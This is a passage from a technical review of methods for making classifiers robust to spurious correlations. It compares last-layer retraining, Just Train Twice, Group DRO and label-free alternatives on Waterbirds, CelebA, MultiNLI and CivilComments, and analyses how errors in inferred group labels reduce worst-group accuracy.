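Kirichenko and colleagues tried to raise it with Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which the original textures are gone and only shape is a reliable guide to the class. They compared a new head on frozen ImageNet features with ResNet-50s trained in full:

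| What was trained, and on which images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| New head only, Stylized ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Full network, Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| New head only, both sets | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Full network, both sets | 34.7% | 74.6% |

When trained on stylized images alone, the new head achieved about a fifth of the increase that full training did. It had 1.2 million training images, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap. The frozen features probably contain too little shape information, or contain it in a form that a linear head can't separate from texture.

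In the last two rows, however, the training set also includes ordinary images. Texture is still useful for half of the data, and full training has almost no advantage over training a new head. Being able to change the features helps only when the training data favor different ones.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, by Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), examines the same question in medical images. The task is to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. In the training data, 46% of benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin and no malignant image does. Le and colleagues digitally added patches to malignant images to create the missing group for the balanced validation and test sets. They then applied DFR to a ResNet-50.

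| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one on which ERM does worst, so they report an improvement in worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, it rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group.

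Activation maps, which estimate the image regions that a feature responds to, suggest that the new head still uses the patch. DFR set the weights of 96% of the features to zero. Of the features with large weights, some responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. The head can't keep such a feature's response to the lesion and drop its response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not hold for other datasets.

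The accuracies in the table also cast doubt on whether the ERM network took a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. If it had, it should do worse on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without, and it doesn't. Its poor accuracy on malignant lesions may be mostly due to benign images outnumbering malignant ones by more than seven to one in training. After DFR, accuracy is higher with a patch than without one in both classes, possibly because the new head learned to tell real patches, which are all on benign lesions, from the digitally added ones. In that case, the model would still rely on the patch, but the cause would be the balanced data and not the frozen features.

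Chew and Wang's experiments provide more direct evidence, because on Dominoes they could swap each half of an image separately. They used photographs as the core feature and digits as the spurious one. If $f$ is the network's output, and $x_{\text{core}\to}$ is the image with its core half replaced by that of another image, the effect of the core half is

$$E_{\text{core}}(x)=\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\text{core}\to})\rVert_1$$

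where the bars add up the absolute changes. $E_{\text{spu}}$ is the same for the digit. Their measure is the average of $E_{\text{core}}/(E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}})$, the core feature's share of the total effect. A network trained on data without the correlation scored 95.6%, ERM scored 69.9% and DFR 81.6%. So DFR removed a little under half of the excess influence of the digit.

Chew and Wang attribute the rest to *global average pooling*, the step just before the head in ResNet and many similar networks. For each feature, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of responses, one per image location, and pooling replaces the grid with its average. Suppose the grid has four locations, and a feature responds with 4 to a truck's wheel in one corner or a digit's stroke in another, and with 0 everywhere else. The average is 1 in both cases, so the number the head receives can't be used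 to distinguish the wheel from the stroke.

Before pooling, the two were usually separate. Individual locations responded almost entirely to one half of the image, while a feature's whole grid responded to both. Chew and Wang therefore replace the plain average with a weighted one:

$$h_j(x)=\sum_{p} a_{j,p}(x)\,A_{j,p}(x)$$

Here $A_{j,p}$ is the response of feature $j$ at location $p$, and a small attention module computes the weights $a_{j,p}$ from the image. Training this module and a new head on the balanced data, with the convolutional layers frozen, raised the core feature's share to 95.2%, practically the same as for the network trained without the correlation.

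The extra parameters don't explain the gain, because retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head involves more weights than the attention module and reached only 85.7%. Accuracy improved less than the measure of influence did. With attention pooling instead of DFR, minority-group accuracy rose from 75.6% to 79.0% on Dominoes and from 73.3% to 74.6% on Waterbirds. There was no real gain on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

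In networks with average pooling, information about the core feature may still be available before pooling if the core and spurious features are in different parts of the image. A poor probe result on the pooled features therefore doesn't always mean that all the weights need retraining.

### Information lost in earlier layers

A network can also discard information gradually, since its last layers have to keep only the information that helps predict the training labels. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, tested a head with access to every layer. They concatenated the features of all layers and fitted a linear classifier on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes all of a feature's weights to zero together. They then trained a new head on the features with the largest weights.

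| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | HAM10000 (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, last-layer features | 86.0% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| DFR, selected features from all layers | 88.6% | 90.9% | 69.7% |

The gain on CelebA is larger than the variation between runs, but the all-layer result is about the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with last-layer features alone. The gain on HAM10000 is smaller than the standard deviation of DFR's own runs (2.6 points), and the extra features reduced performance on Waterbirds. Most of the selected features came from the later layers. These results are compatible with some loss of information, but they don't show that the loss is large.

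Retraining slightly more than the head hasn't helped much either. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last two layers of ResNet-50 on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was unchanged on Waterbirds and about one point lower on CelebA. They also cite work on *surgical fine-tuning*, which retrains only selected layers. In that work, the best layers to retrain depended on how the data had changed, and the last layer was a good choice for spurious correlations.

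### A test to run before choosing a repair

ColorMNIST shows that the original network's worst-group accuracy isn't enough to choose between last-layer retraining and full fine-tuning. A probe on the frozen features takes little compute and can help with that choice. It needs held-out examples from every group, split into one set for fitting the probe and another for testing it.

1. Fit a regularized linear head on a group-balanced sample of the first part, and measure its accuracy for each group on the second.
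2. Repeat this with half as many fitting examples. If accuracy falls a lot, the probe is short of data, and its score underestimates the features.
3. Fit the same kind of head to the pretrained network before any ERM training. If this does better, ERM has damaged the features, perhaps because of noisy class labels.
4. Fit a head to the features of a stronger pretrained network, to get an idea of what is achievable.
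5. If possible, replace the spurious feature in some test images, for example by pasting birds onto other backgrounds, and count how many predictions change.

If the new head comes close to the stronger network's result and its predictions rarely change in step 5, full-network training can add little. If the new head is no better than the original one, the weighting of the features wasn't the problem. If the score is low and doesn't improve with more data, the problem is probably the features, and it is worth trying a different pretrained network, attention pooling or full training. A small nonlinear head can help show whether the information is missing or a linear layer just can't extract it, though it overfits more easily.

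Small groups limit the precision of this test. Half of the Waterbirds validation set contains about 66 waterbirds on land. If the true accuracy on such images is 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.7 points, so a difference of two or three points between repairs is weak evidence that one is better. Repeating the test with several random splits makes the result less dependent on any one split.

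Errors in the inferred group labels can distort the test in either direction. Errors in the data used to fit the head leave it with some weight on the spurious feature, so the frozen features seem worse than they are. Errors in the data used to evaluate the head put easy majority images into the minority group, so the head seems better than it is.

The two distortions can nearly cancel. In the earlier example with one core and one spurious feature, the best head is right 84% of the time in every group. Suppose a random half of the examples labelled minority are actually majority examples, and every example labelled majority is labelled correctly. In a sample balanced by these labels, the class and the spurious attribute still have a correlation of 0.5. Least squares then gives the core and spurious features weights of 0.44 and 0.22 instead of 0.5 and 0, and the head is right on 69% of true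 minority examples and 93% of majority ones. Measured with the same faulty labels, its minority accuracy is the average of the two, 81%. This is so close to 84% that it gives little reason to suspect either the labels or the head.

The best protection is to have a person check the labels of the smallest groups in the data used to measure accuracy, which on Waterbirds means a few hundred images at most. With those labels corrected, the same head would score 69%. That score could still be mistaken for evidence of poor features, so the next step is to correct the labels in the data used to fit the head as well, then rerun the probe. If accuracy rises to 84%, the features were adequate.

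Checking individual labels won't help if the description uses the wrong attribute, such as flight instead of the background. Step 5 offers some protection, because predictions that change with the background show that the model relies on it, even when no group label includes it.

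## How much do group labels add over methods that use none?

Several methods improve worst-group accuracy without a group label on any training example. They use information that is already available, such as each example's class and the classifier's mistakes. Inferring group labels is worth the effort only if it works better than these methods.

### Balancing the classes

The simplest alternative is to retrain the last layer on data that gives equal weight to each class instead of each group. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compares this with retraining on unbalanced data and with its own version of DFR, using half of the validation set each time. The table gives the smallest group's share of the retraining data, calculated from the group counts, followed by worst-group accuracy.

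| | No balancing | Balanced by class | Balanced by group (DFR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% / 88.0% | 25.0% / 92.6% | 25.0% / 92.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% / 41.9% | 3.0% / 73.7% | 25.0% / 87.0% |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | 4.7% / 57.6% | 18.7% / 80.4% | 25.0% / 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% / 64.6% | 0.7% / 64.7% | 16.7% / 70.8% |

Within each dataset, accuracy rises with the smallest group's share. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and group labels add nothing. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing has no effect. Group labels help most on CelebA, adding 13 points, because only 6% of the blond people are men.

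Retraining achieves much of its gain even when the groups are only roughly balanced. LaBonte and colleagues started from a group-balanced set and replaced some of the worst group's examples with others from the same class, keeping the total size fixed. With a quarter of the worst group's examples left, retraining achieved 67% of the improvement over ERM that the fully balanced set gave, averaged over the four datasets.

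### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu and colleagues, also uses the classifier's mistakes. It trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training set and keeps the other 20% for the last layer. For each held-out example $i$, the network gives some probability $\hat p_i$ to the correct class $y_i$. AFR turns these probabilities into weights:

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

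Here $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, and $\gamma\ge 0$ sets how strongly AFR favours examples that the network gets wrong. With $\gamma=0$, the weights depend only on the class, so AFR becomes class balancing. AFR computes the weights once, then retrains the last layer on the weighted loss with a penalty for moving far from the original layer.

Suppose the held-out set contains 20 waterbirds. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for each of the 19 on water and 0.10 for the one on land. With $\gamma=4$, each bird on water has a factor of $e^{-3.8}\approx0.022$, for a total of 0.425, and the bird on land has a factor of $e^{-0.4}\approx0.670$. The land bird's share of the waterbird weight rises from 5% to 61%, and $\gamma=3.5$ would give the two groups almost equal weight.

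Now suppose the network also gives a probability of 0.10 to three of the birds on water. Those three get the same weight as the bird on land, so no value of $\gamma$ can raise that bird's share of the total weight above a quarter. Something similar happens on CelebA. According to the test accuracies in *Just Train Twice*, ERM misclassifies 53% of blond men and 11% of blond women. The training set has 16 times as many blond women as blond men, so at these rates ERM misclassifies about 3.4 blond women for every blond man it misclassifies.

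Qiu and colleagues tested whether a better weighting formula could balance the groups in CelebA. They trained a neural network to produce the most balanced weights possible from the classifier's predictions and the true class, but it couldn't balance the groups either. AFR reached 82.0% on CelebA, while retraining on the same data with weights set from true group labels reached 86%.

AFR comes closer to balance on Waterbirds. With $\gamma=4.4$, the two minority groups received 46% of the total weight, although they make up 5% of the training data. But a 20% split has only about 11 waterbirds on land, so much of that weight falls on very few images.

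### Selective last-layer fine-tuning

LaBonte and colleagues also introduced selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), which picks a small set of held-out examples instead of weighting all of them. Its best version selects the $n$ examples on which the predicted probabilities of the fully trained network and an earlier checkpoint from the same run differ most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then fine-tunes the original last layer on these examples with class-balanced batches. Only the selected examples need class labels, sometimes as few as 20.

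Disagreement can reveal minority examples even when the earlier checkpoint relies less on the spurious feature than the final network does. This matters on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls as training continues. Selecting the final network's errors instead works badly there, as the table of worst-group accuracies shows:

| Examples used for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (4 groups) | MultiNLI |
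|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements between checkpoints | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Errors of the final network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |

The version that selects examples by disagreement is within about three points of the same researchers' DFR on every dataset. Selecting by errors is less reliable because misclassified examples include noisy or very hard ones. On MultiNLI, the fine-tuned layer sometimes misclassified all of its own selected examples.

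On CelebA, random selection scored 80.2%, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set, even though its group balance was no better. LaBonte and colleagues take this as a sign that balance may not be the whole explanation. But the results for random selection varied by 6.4 points between runs, and they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which they did not do for class-balanced retraining.

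### Just Train Twice

For the full network, the standard method without training group labels is *Just Train Twice*, or JTT:

1. Train a network with ERM, but stop early, before it can memorize every example.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
3. Train a second network on the whole training set, with every example in the error set repeated many times.

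The published precision, recall and group frequencies imply that the Waterbirds error set had about 258 images. It contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, about 69 of the 184 landbirds on water, 136 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 4 landbirds on land. If each image in the error set counted 50 times, waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2% of the training data to 14%. The method can therefore improve the balance a lot even though fewer than one in five images in the error set belongs to the worst group.

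The 136 waterbirds on water look like mistakes in the selection, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. They help because waterbirds are the rarer class. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the particular images mattered much less than the mix of groups.

The table compares both repairs with and without group labels. The two methods that use true labels are in the third and fifth rows.

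| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (16 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Last layer, AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| Last layer, DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Full network, JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Full network, Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

True group labels add 1.3 to 6.3 points when retraining the last layer and 0.6 to 7.8 when fine-tuning the full network. Part of DFR's lead over AFR on Waterbirds probably comes from the data it retrains on, which is the balanced validation set.

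The Group DRO objective does much worse without group labels. Its closest equivalent minimizes the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training examples, chosen as those with the highest current loss. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) reports 75.9% for this method on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. The high-loss set keeps changing during training and often contains many majority examples, whereas JTT's error set stays fixed.

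AFR, SELF and JTT still need true group labels on validation data, because they use worst-group accuracy to choose their settings. When JTT's settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ERM on both.

### Why does retraining the last layer help?

LaBonte and colleagues split the data at random, trained a network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing only the classes in both stages. This beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Better group balance did not seem to explain the gain, because both parts had the same group imbalance. They called the result a "free lunch" and did not establish its cause.

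Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, first suspected a combination of two effects. The first is *neural collapse*, in which each class's training features shrink toward a single point. The majority group would dominate that point, so the original last layer would suit that group best. Held-out features would not have collapsed. The second effect is that gradient descent on them would then approach the max-margin classifier, which treats groups more equally under some conditions.

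To test for collapse, they measured

$$\text{NC}_1=\frac{1}{m}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of features around their class averages, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the class averages themselves and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would make this zero. The exact calculation needs about 150 gigabytes of memory for ResNet-50, so they estimated it from random vectors with about 2 megabytes.

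The measure fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

The results did not support the max-margin explanation either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer still pointed in a different direction from the max-margin classifier. In theory, convergence is slow, with a worst-case rate of $\log\log t/\log t$ after $t$ steps, which falls only from 0.28 at a thousand steps to 0.19 at a million.

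Hill and colleagues also correlated each group's test accuracy with its smallest margin, the score of the correctly classified held-out example nearest the boundary. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments and 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI. These correlations are weaker evidence than the slow convergence, because the smallest margin depends on a single example and there were only three runs.

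Their main experiment, described earlier, tested the remaining factor, group balance. It compared five ratios of minority to majority examples in each stage, while keeping the classes equal and the amount of data fixed. Retraining helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it lowered accuracy when the held-out set was less balanced.

For each held-out ratio, they then correlated the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining with that of ERM:

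| | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| CelebA | 0.74 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| MultiNLI | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

The two accuracies rise and fall together, but each correlation seems to be based on only five pairs of values. The direct comparison is stronger evidence because the same procedure helped or hurt depending on which stage had the better balance.

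The result also holds at the datasets' natural group sizes. On all four datasets, without class balancing, last-layer retraining was either worse than ERM trained on all the data or within one standard deviation of it.

Hill and colleagues attribute most of the "free lunch" to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in their ERM baseline by sampling the rare class more often, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse when a full network is trained this way on CelebA or CivilComments. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes restores the lost accuracy, and the result can match the best class-balanced ERM network even when the starting network is poor.

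Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, describes the same collapse for weighted losses and warns that discarding examples has its own drawback. On Waterbirds, for example, cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water backgrounds.

Hill and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds results to the balanced validation set. That explains the 92.6% from class balancing, but it can't explain the gain from a random split, where both parts were equally imbalanced. On CelebA and CivilComments, they also found three combinations of balancing methods in which retraining beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. Balance is therefore the main cause, though perhaps not the only one.

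### What an inferred label can add

In last-layer retraining, a group label affects only how much weight an example gets or how often it appears, because the features are fixed and the loss uses the class label. Two sets of group labels that lead to the same example weights therefore lead to the same last layer, even if they come from very different descriptions. Group DRO on the last layer is not really an exception, because its solution is also the solution for some fixed set of group weights.

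An inferred label can thus help only by balancing the groups better than class balancing does. In the CelebA validation set, blond men make up 3% of the total weight after class balancing and 25% after balancing on true group labels. With CLIP's 2.9% error rate from the earlier example, about a third of the images labelled "blond men" would show women, so a sample balanced on those labels would be about 17% blond men. Fairly accurate inferred labels would therefore provide most of the improvement in balance that true group labels give over class labels.

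Group labels add much less on Waterbirds, the other image benchmark. Class balancing already equalizes group sizes in the Waterbirds validation set, so even perfect labels can't improve the balance there. A high Waterbirds score from retraining on that set is therefore no evidence that the inferred labels were useful.

### Newer methods without training group labels

The earlier methods still lack a way to choose settings without true group labels. EVaLS, introduced in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024), provides one. It retrains the last layer on the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss held-out examples from each class. To choose $k$ and the other settings, it uses the ERM network's predictions to split separate validation data into two parts that differ as much as possible in how the predictions relate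 to the class. It then uses the lowest accuracy on any class in either part in place of worst-group accuracy.

This works only if the two parts contain different shares of the minority group. On the datasets with strong spurious correlations, the shares differed by 28.7 percentage points on average. The difference was 0.8 points in CivilComments' minority class and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two MultiNLI classes, so Ghaznavi and colleagues don't apply the full method to either dataset.

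Evidential Alignment, introduced by Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, chooses its settings by the lowest accuracy on any class. It first trains a last layer that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\ge0$ for each of $K$ classes, and computes an uncertainty

$$u(x)=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k(x)+1)}$$

The method then retrains the last layer on class-balanced batches, giving correctly classified examples a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of $u$. Ye and colleagues say this gives misclassified examples more weight, but $u$ cannot exceed 1. For example, with two classes and evidence of 8 and 0, $u$ is 0.2. Either the code differs from the formula or the gains come from something else, such as the regularization, which improved results on CelebA.

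*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the full network without group labels for the training data. It computes each class's average feature vector and measures how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other's. It then splits the training data at the median of this measure and penalizes differences between the two halves during further training. Minority images make up 5% of the Waterbirds training data, so even a split that put all of them in the less typical half would make them only 10% of that half.

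ProME then uses true group labels from the validation set to fit a DFR-style last layer to several saved checkpoints, and keeps the best. It therefore needs group labels, unlike EVaLS.

| Worst-group accuracy | True group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVaLS | nothing | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| Evidential Alignment | nothing | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| XRM with Group DRO | nothing | 88.1% | 89.1% |
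| ProME | last layer and settings | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| DFR | last layer and settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Evidential Alignment does no better than plain class balancing on Waterbirds but about 11 points better on CelebA. It scored 74.5% on MultiNLI, close to DFR's best result. It scored 80.2% on CivilComments, but the ranking there is unreliable because the published comparison mixes 4-group and 16-group results for other methods.

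ProME's advantage over DFR is small on the image datasets. In a controlled test on Waterbirds, ProME's network scored 78.9% before last-layer retraining and 90.3% after. Four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 points before retraining and by 1.25 after, so most of the gain came from retraining the last layer on labelled data. ProME's 78.7% on the 16-group version of CivilComments is well above DFR's 70.1%, but the DFR figure comes from an older study with a different protocol.

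XRM is the most demanding baseline for full-network training. It infers groups without true group labels, and Group DRO then trains on the inferred groups. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, this combination matched Group DRO with true labels on CelebA (89.1% against 88.9%) and beat it on CivilComments (72.2% against 70.0%), but trailed it by 3.3 points on Waterbirds. RAD, another label-free method, infers the minority from the errors of a strongly regularized classifier.

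Group labels can be a disadvantage when they cover only one of several misleading cues. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which image style and colour both correlated with the class. When the colour correlation was 95%, DFR with labels for style alone scored about 35 points lower than DFR with labels for both. EVaLS, which used neither set of labels, did better than DFR with style labels alone. Labels inferred from a description that names only one cue would have the same gap.

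## How much do wrong group labels hurt each method?

An inferred label can be wrong even when the description names the right cue, for example when CLIP mistakes a beach for open water. This kind of *wrong group label* gives an image the wrong value of the spurious feature but doesn't change its class label. A *wrong class label*, such as "waterbird" for a landbird, affects what the classifier learns to predict, while a wrong background label only affects how much weight the image gets.

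### Random errors in last-layer retraining

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, calculate what random errors cost a last layer that is fitted to balanced data. (Stromberg also led *Thumb on the Scale*, the study of class weights.) Their theorem covers a least-squares fit to unlimited data, with two classes and two values of the spurious feature. It makes four assumptions:

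- The features have the same covariance in every group, and a symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian.
- The two classes are equally common, and so are the two minority groups.
- Changing the class shifts the average features by the same amount for both values of the spurious feature.
- That shift is perpendicular to the shift from changing the spurious feature, with distances in units of the noise.

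Let $\pi$ be each minority group's share of the data, and let each spurious-feature label be wrong with probability $p$, whatever the example looks like. Each group marked as minority then has the share

$$m=(1-p)\,\pi+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right)$$

The first term is the real minority examples that keep their label, and the second is majority examples that arrive by mistake. Balancing brings each marked group to a quarter of the data. The true share of each minority group is then

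$$\pi'=\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{4m}+\frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\frac12-m\right)}$$

where the second term counts the minority examples hidden among those marked as majority. With correct labels $\pi'$ is 25%, and with $p=\tfrac12$ it is back to $\pi$. Stromberg and colleagues prove that subsampling and weighting have the same worst-group accuracy under these assumptions, and that it falls steadily with $p$ until it reaches ERM's.

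The earlier example with one core and one spurious feature meets all four assumptions, with $\pi=2.5\%$. If 5% of the labels are wrong, then

$$m=0.95\times0.025+0.05\times0.475=0.02375+0.02375=0.0475$$

so exactly half of the examples marked as minority are real ones. The true share after balancing is

$$\pi'=\frac{0.02375}{0.19}+\frac{0.00125}{1.81}\approx0.125+0.001=12.6\%$$

The class and the spurious attribute therefore keep a correlation of $r=1-4\pi'\approx0.50$, down from 0.9 but not zero. With this correlation, the least-squares equations for the example have the solution

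$$w_c=\frac{1.25-r^2}{2.5-r^2}\approx0.445,\qquad w_s=\frac{r}{2.5-r^2}\approx0.221$$

These are almost exactly the weights in the earlier example of a probe fitted to faulty labels, and the classifier is again right on 69% of minority examples. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Labels flipped | Examples marked minority that are minority | True share of each minority group after balancing | Worst-group accuracy |
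|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25.0% | 84% |
| 1% | 84% | 21.0% | 81% |
| 5% | 50% | 12.6% | 69% |
| 10% | 32% | 8.2% | 56% |
| 20% | 17% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 23% |

Stromberg and colleagues' general accuracy formula gives the same results if it uses the denominator derived in their proof, which differs from the one printed in the theorem.

### Random errors on real data

Stromberg and colleagues also flipped spurious-feature labels at random on five datasets. They fitted the last layer to half of the validation set and used the other half, with correct labels, to choose settings. Where a cell has two numbers, they are worst-group accuracy for subsampling and then for weighting.

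| | Correct labels | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | RAD (no group labels) | No balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 95.7% / 95.2% | 94.8% / 94.6% | 94.3% / 94.0% | 93.2% / 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.8% |
| CelebA | 86.1% / 86.1% | 84.1% / 82.6% | 83.0% / 82.4% | 78.8% / 78.7% | 83.5% | 44.3% |
| MultiNLI | 73.2% / 74.3% | 68.0% / 69.2% | 65.9% / 66.2% | 65.3% / 65.9% | 68.5% | 65.4% |
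| Waterbirds | 92.1% / 90.9% | 91.7% / 91.0% | 92.1% / 91.0% | 92.4% / 90.9% | 92.5% | 87.4% |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | 80.7% / 81.1% | 80.4% / 81.0% | 81.1% / 80.9% | 81.3% / 80.7% | 81.6% | 58.6% |

MultiNLI loses accuracy fastest because its smallest group is a tiny part of its class. Only 2.2% of entailment pairs have a negation word, so when 5% of group labels are flipped, just 30% of the pairs labeled "entailment with negation" actually have one. When 10% are flipped, that share falls to 17%, and balancing on the labels is hardly better than not balancing. In CelebA, 6% of blond people are men, so 55% of the people labeled "blond men" are men when 5% of labels are flipped, and 36% when 10% are.

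CelebA also has a higher floor than the theorem suggests. Wrong gender labels leave the hair labels intact, so balancing the groups with completely random gender labels would still balance the classes. Class balancing alone gave about 74% in the same experiments, compared with 44% without balancing. The theorem doesn't distinguish these two cases because it assumes equal classes.

Wrong group labels have almost no effect on Waterbirds because its validation set is already balanced across backgrounds. With a 20% error rate, about 27 of the 133 waterbirds on land are labeled as on water, and about 27 of the 133 on water are labeled as on land. Both labeled groups still have about 133 images, and a sample balanced on them is still half land and half water. This is the theorem's $\pi=25\%$ case, where $\pi'$ is 25% for every $p$.

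In CivilComments, most of the imbalance is between toxic and non-toxic comments, and class balancing alone reaches 81.6%. Wrong group labels can do little harm on the coloured digits, because a last layer trained without balancing already classifies 91.8% of the worst group correctly.

DFR averages ten balanced fits. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3% with correct group labels, but only from 76.9% to 77.3% with 20% of labels flipped. Averaging reduces the effect of random sampling but doesn't remove a bias that all ten samples share.

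### RAD: ignoring the labels

If group labels are unreliable, one alternative is not to use them. Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), the method that Stromberg and colleagues propose, works on the same saved features as DFR:

1. Fit a linear classifier with a very strong L1 penalty to the unbalanced held-out data. The penalty leaves few features in use, and on skewed data these should be mostly spurious ones.
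2. Mark the examples that this classifier gets wrong as minority.
3. Fit the final layer to all the examples, multiplying the loss of the marked ones by a constant factor.

Switching the first step's penalty to L2 lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but barely changed it on Waterbirds or the coloured digits.

RAD beats both subsampling and weighting when at least 15% of group labels are flipped on the coloured digits, and at least 10% on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, it is slightly ahead even with correct labels. At 5%, RAD beats only weighting on CelebA and only subsampling on MultiNLI, although the paper's abstract puts the crossover at 5% for several datasets.

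RAD ignores the group labels, so when they are correct it scores 2.6 points lower on CelebA and almost 6 points lower on MultiNLI than the better of the two methods that use them. RAD still depends on some group labels, because both its penalties and its weighting factor are chosen by worst-group accuracy on the half of the validation set with correct labels.

### Why Group DRO may tolerate more errors

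DFR gives each labeled group a fixed quarter of the data. Group DRO raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, which can partly make up for wrong labels.

In the two-feature example with 5% of the labels flipped, half of the examples in each marked minority group are really majority examples. Weighting all four marked groups equally therefore leaves the data 75% majority. Group DRO can move all its weight to the two marked minority groups, because their average loss stays the highest as long as the classifier does worse on real minority examples. The weighted data are then balanced again between majority and minority examples, so worst-group accuracy stays at 84%.

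When 10% of the group labels are flipped, only 32% of the examples labeled as minority actually are, so even putting all the weight on them can't balance the groups. Group DRO reaches 75% in this case, compared with 56% for fixed balancing. When 20% are flipped, Group DRO reaches 58% and fixed balancing 38%.

These figures assume a squared loss and unlimited data. On real data, putting most of the weight on a small group encourages overfitting. Group DRO's advantage comes from its objective rather than from training the whole network, so it should also hold when only the last layer is trained.

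### Spread Spurious Attribute

Results from *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which uses imperfect group labels, are consistent with this. The method trains a network to predict the spurious feature from a small set of human group labels, then runs Group DRO on the network's predictions for the whole training set.

The predictor learns from the labelled images and from its own confident predictions on unlabelled ones. A single confidence threshold favours the majority, because the predictor becomes confident about common groups first. Nam and colleagues therefore require a confidence of 0.95 for the rarest group and adjust the other thresholds so that each group contributes about the same number of examples. On CelebA, with 5% of the validation labels, this raised the rarest group's share of the examples used from 0.68% to 29.5%. They also split the training set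 in three, so that no image gets its final label from a network trained on it.

| Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (16 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |
| Predicted, from all validation labels | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Predicted, from 5% of validation labels | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 69.5% |

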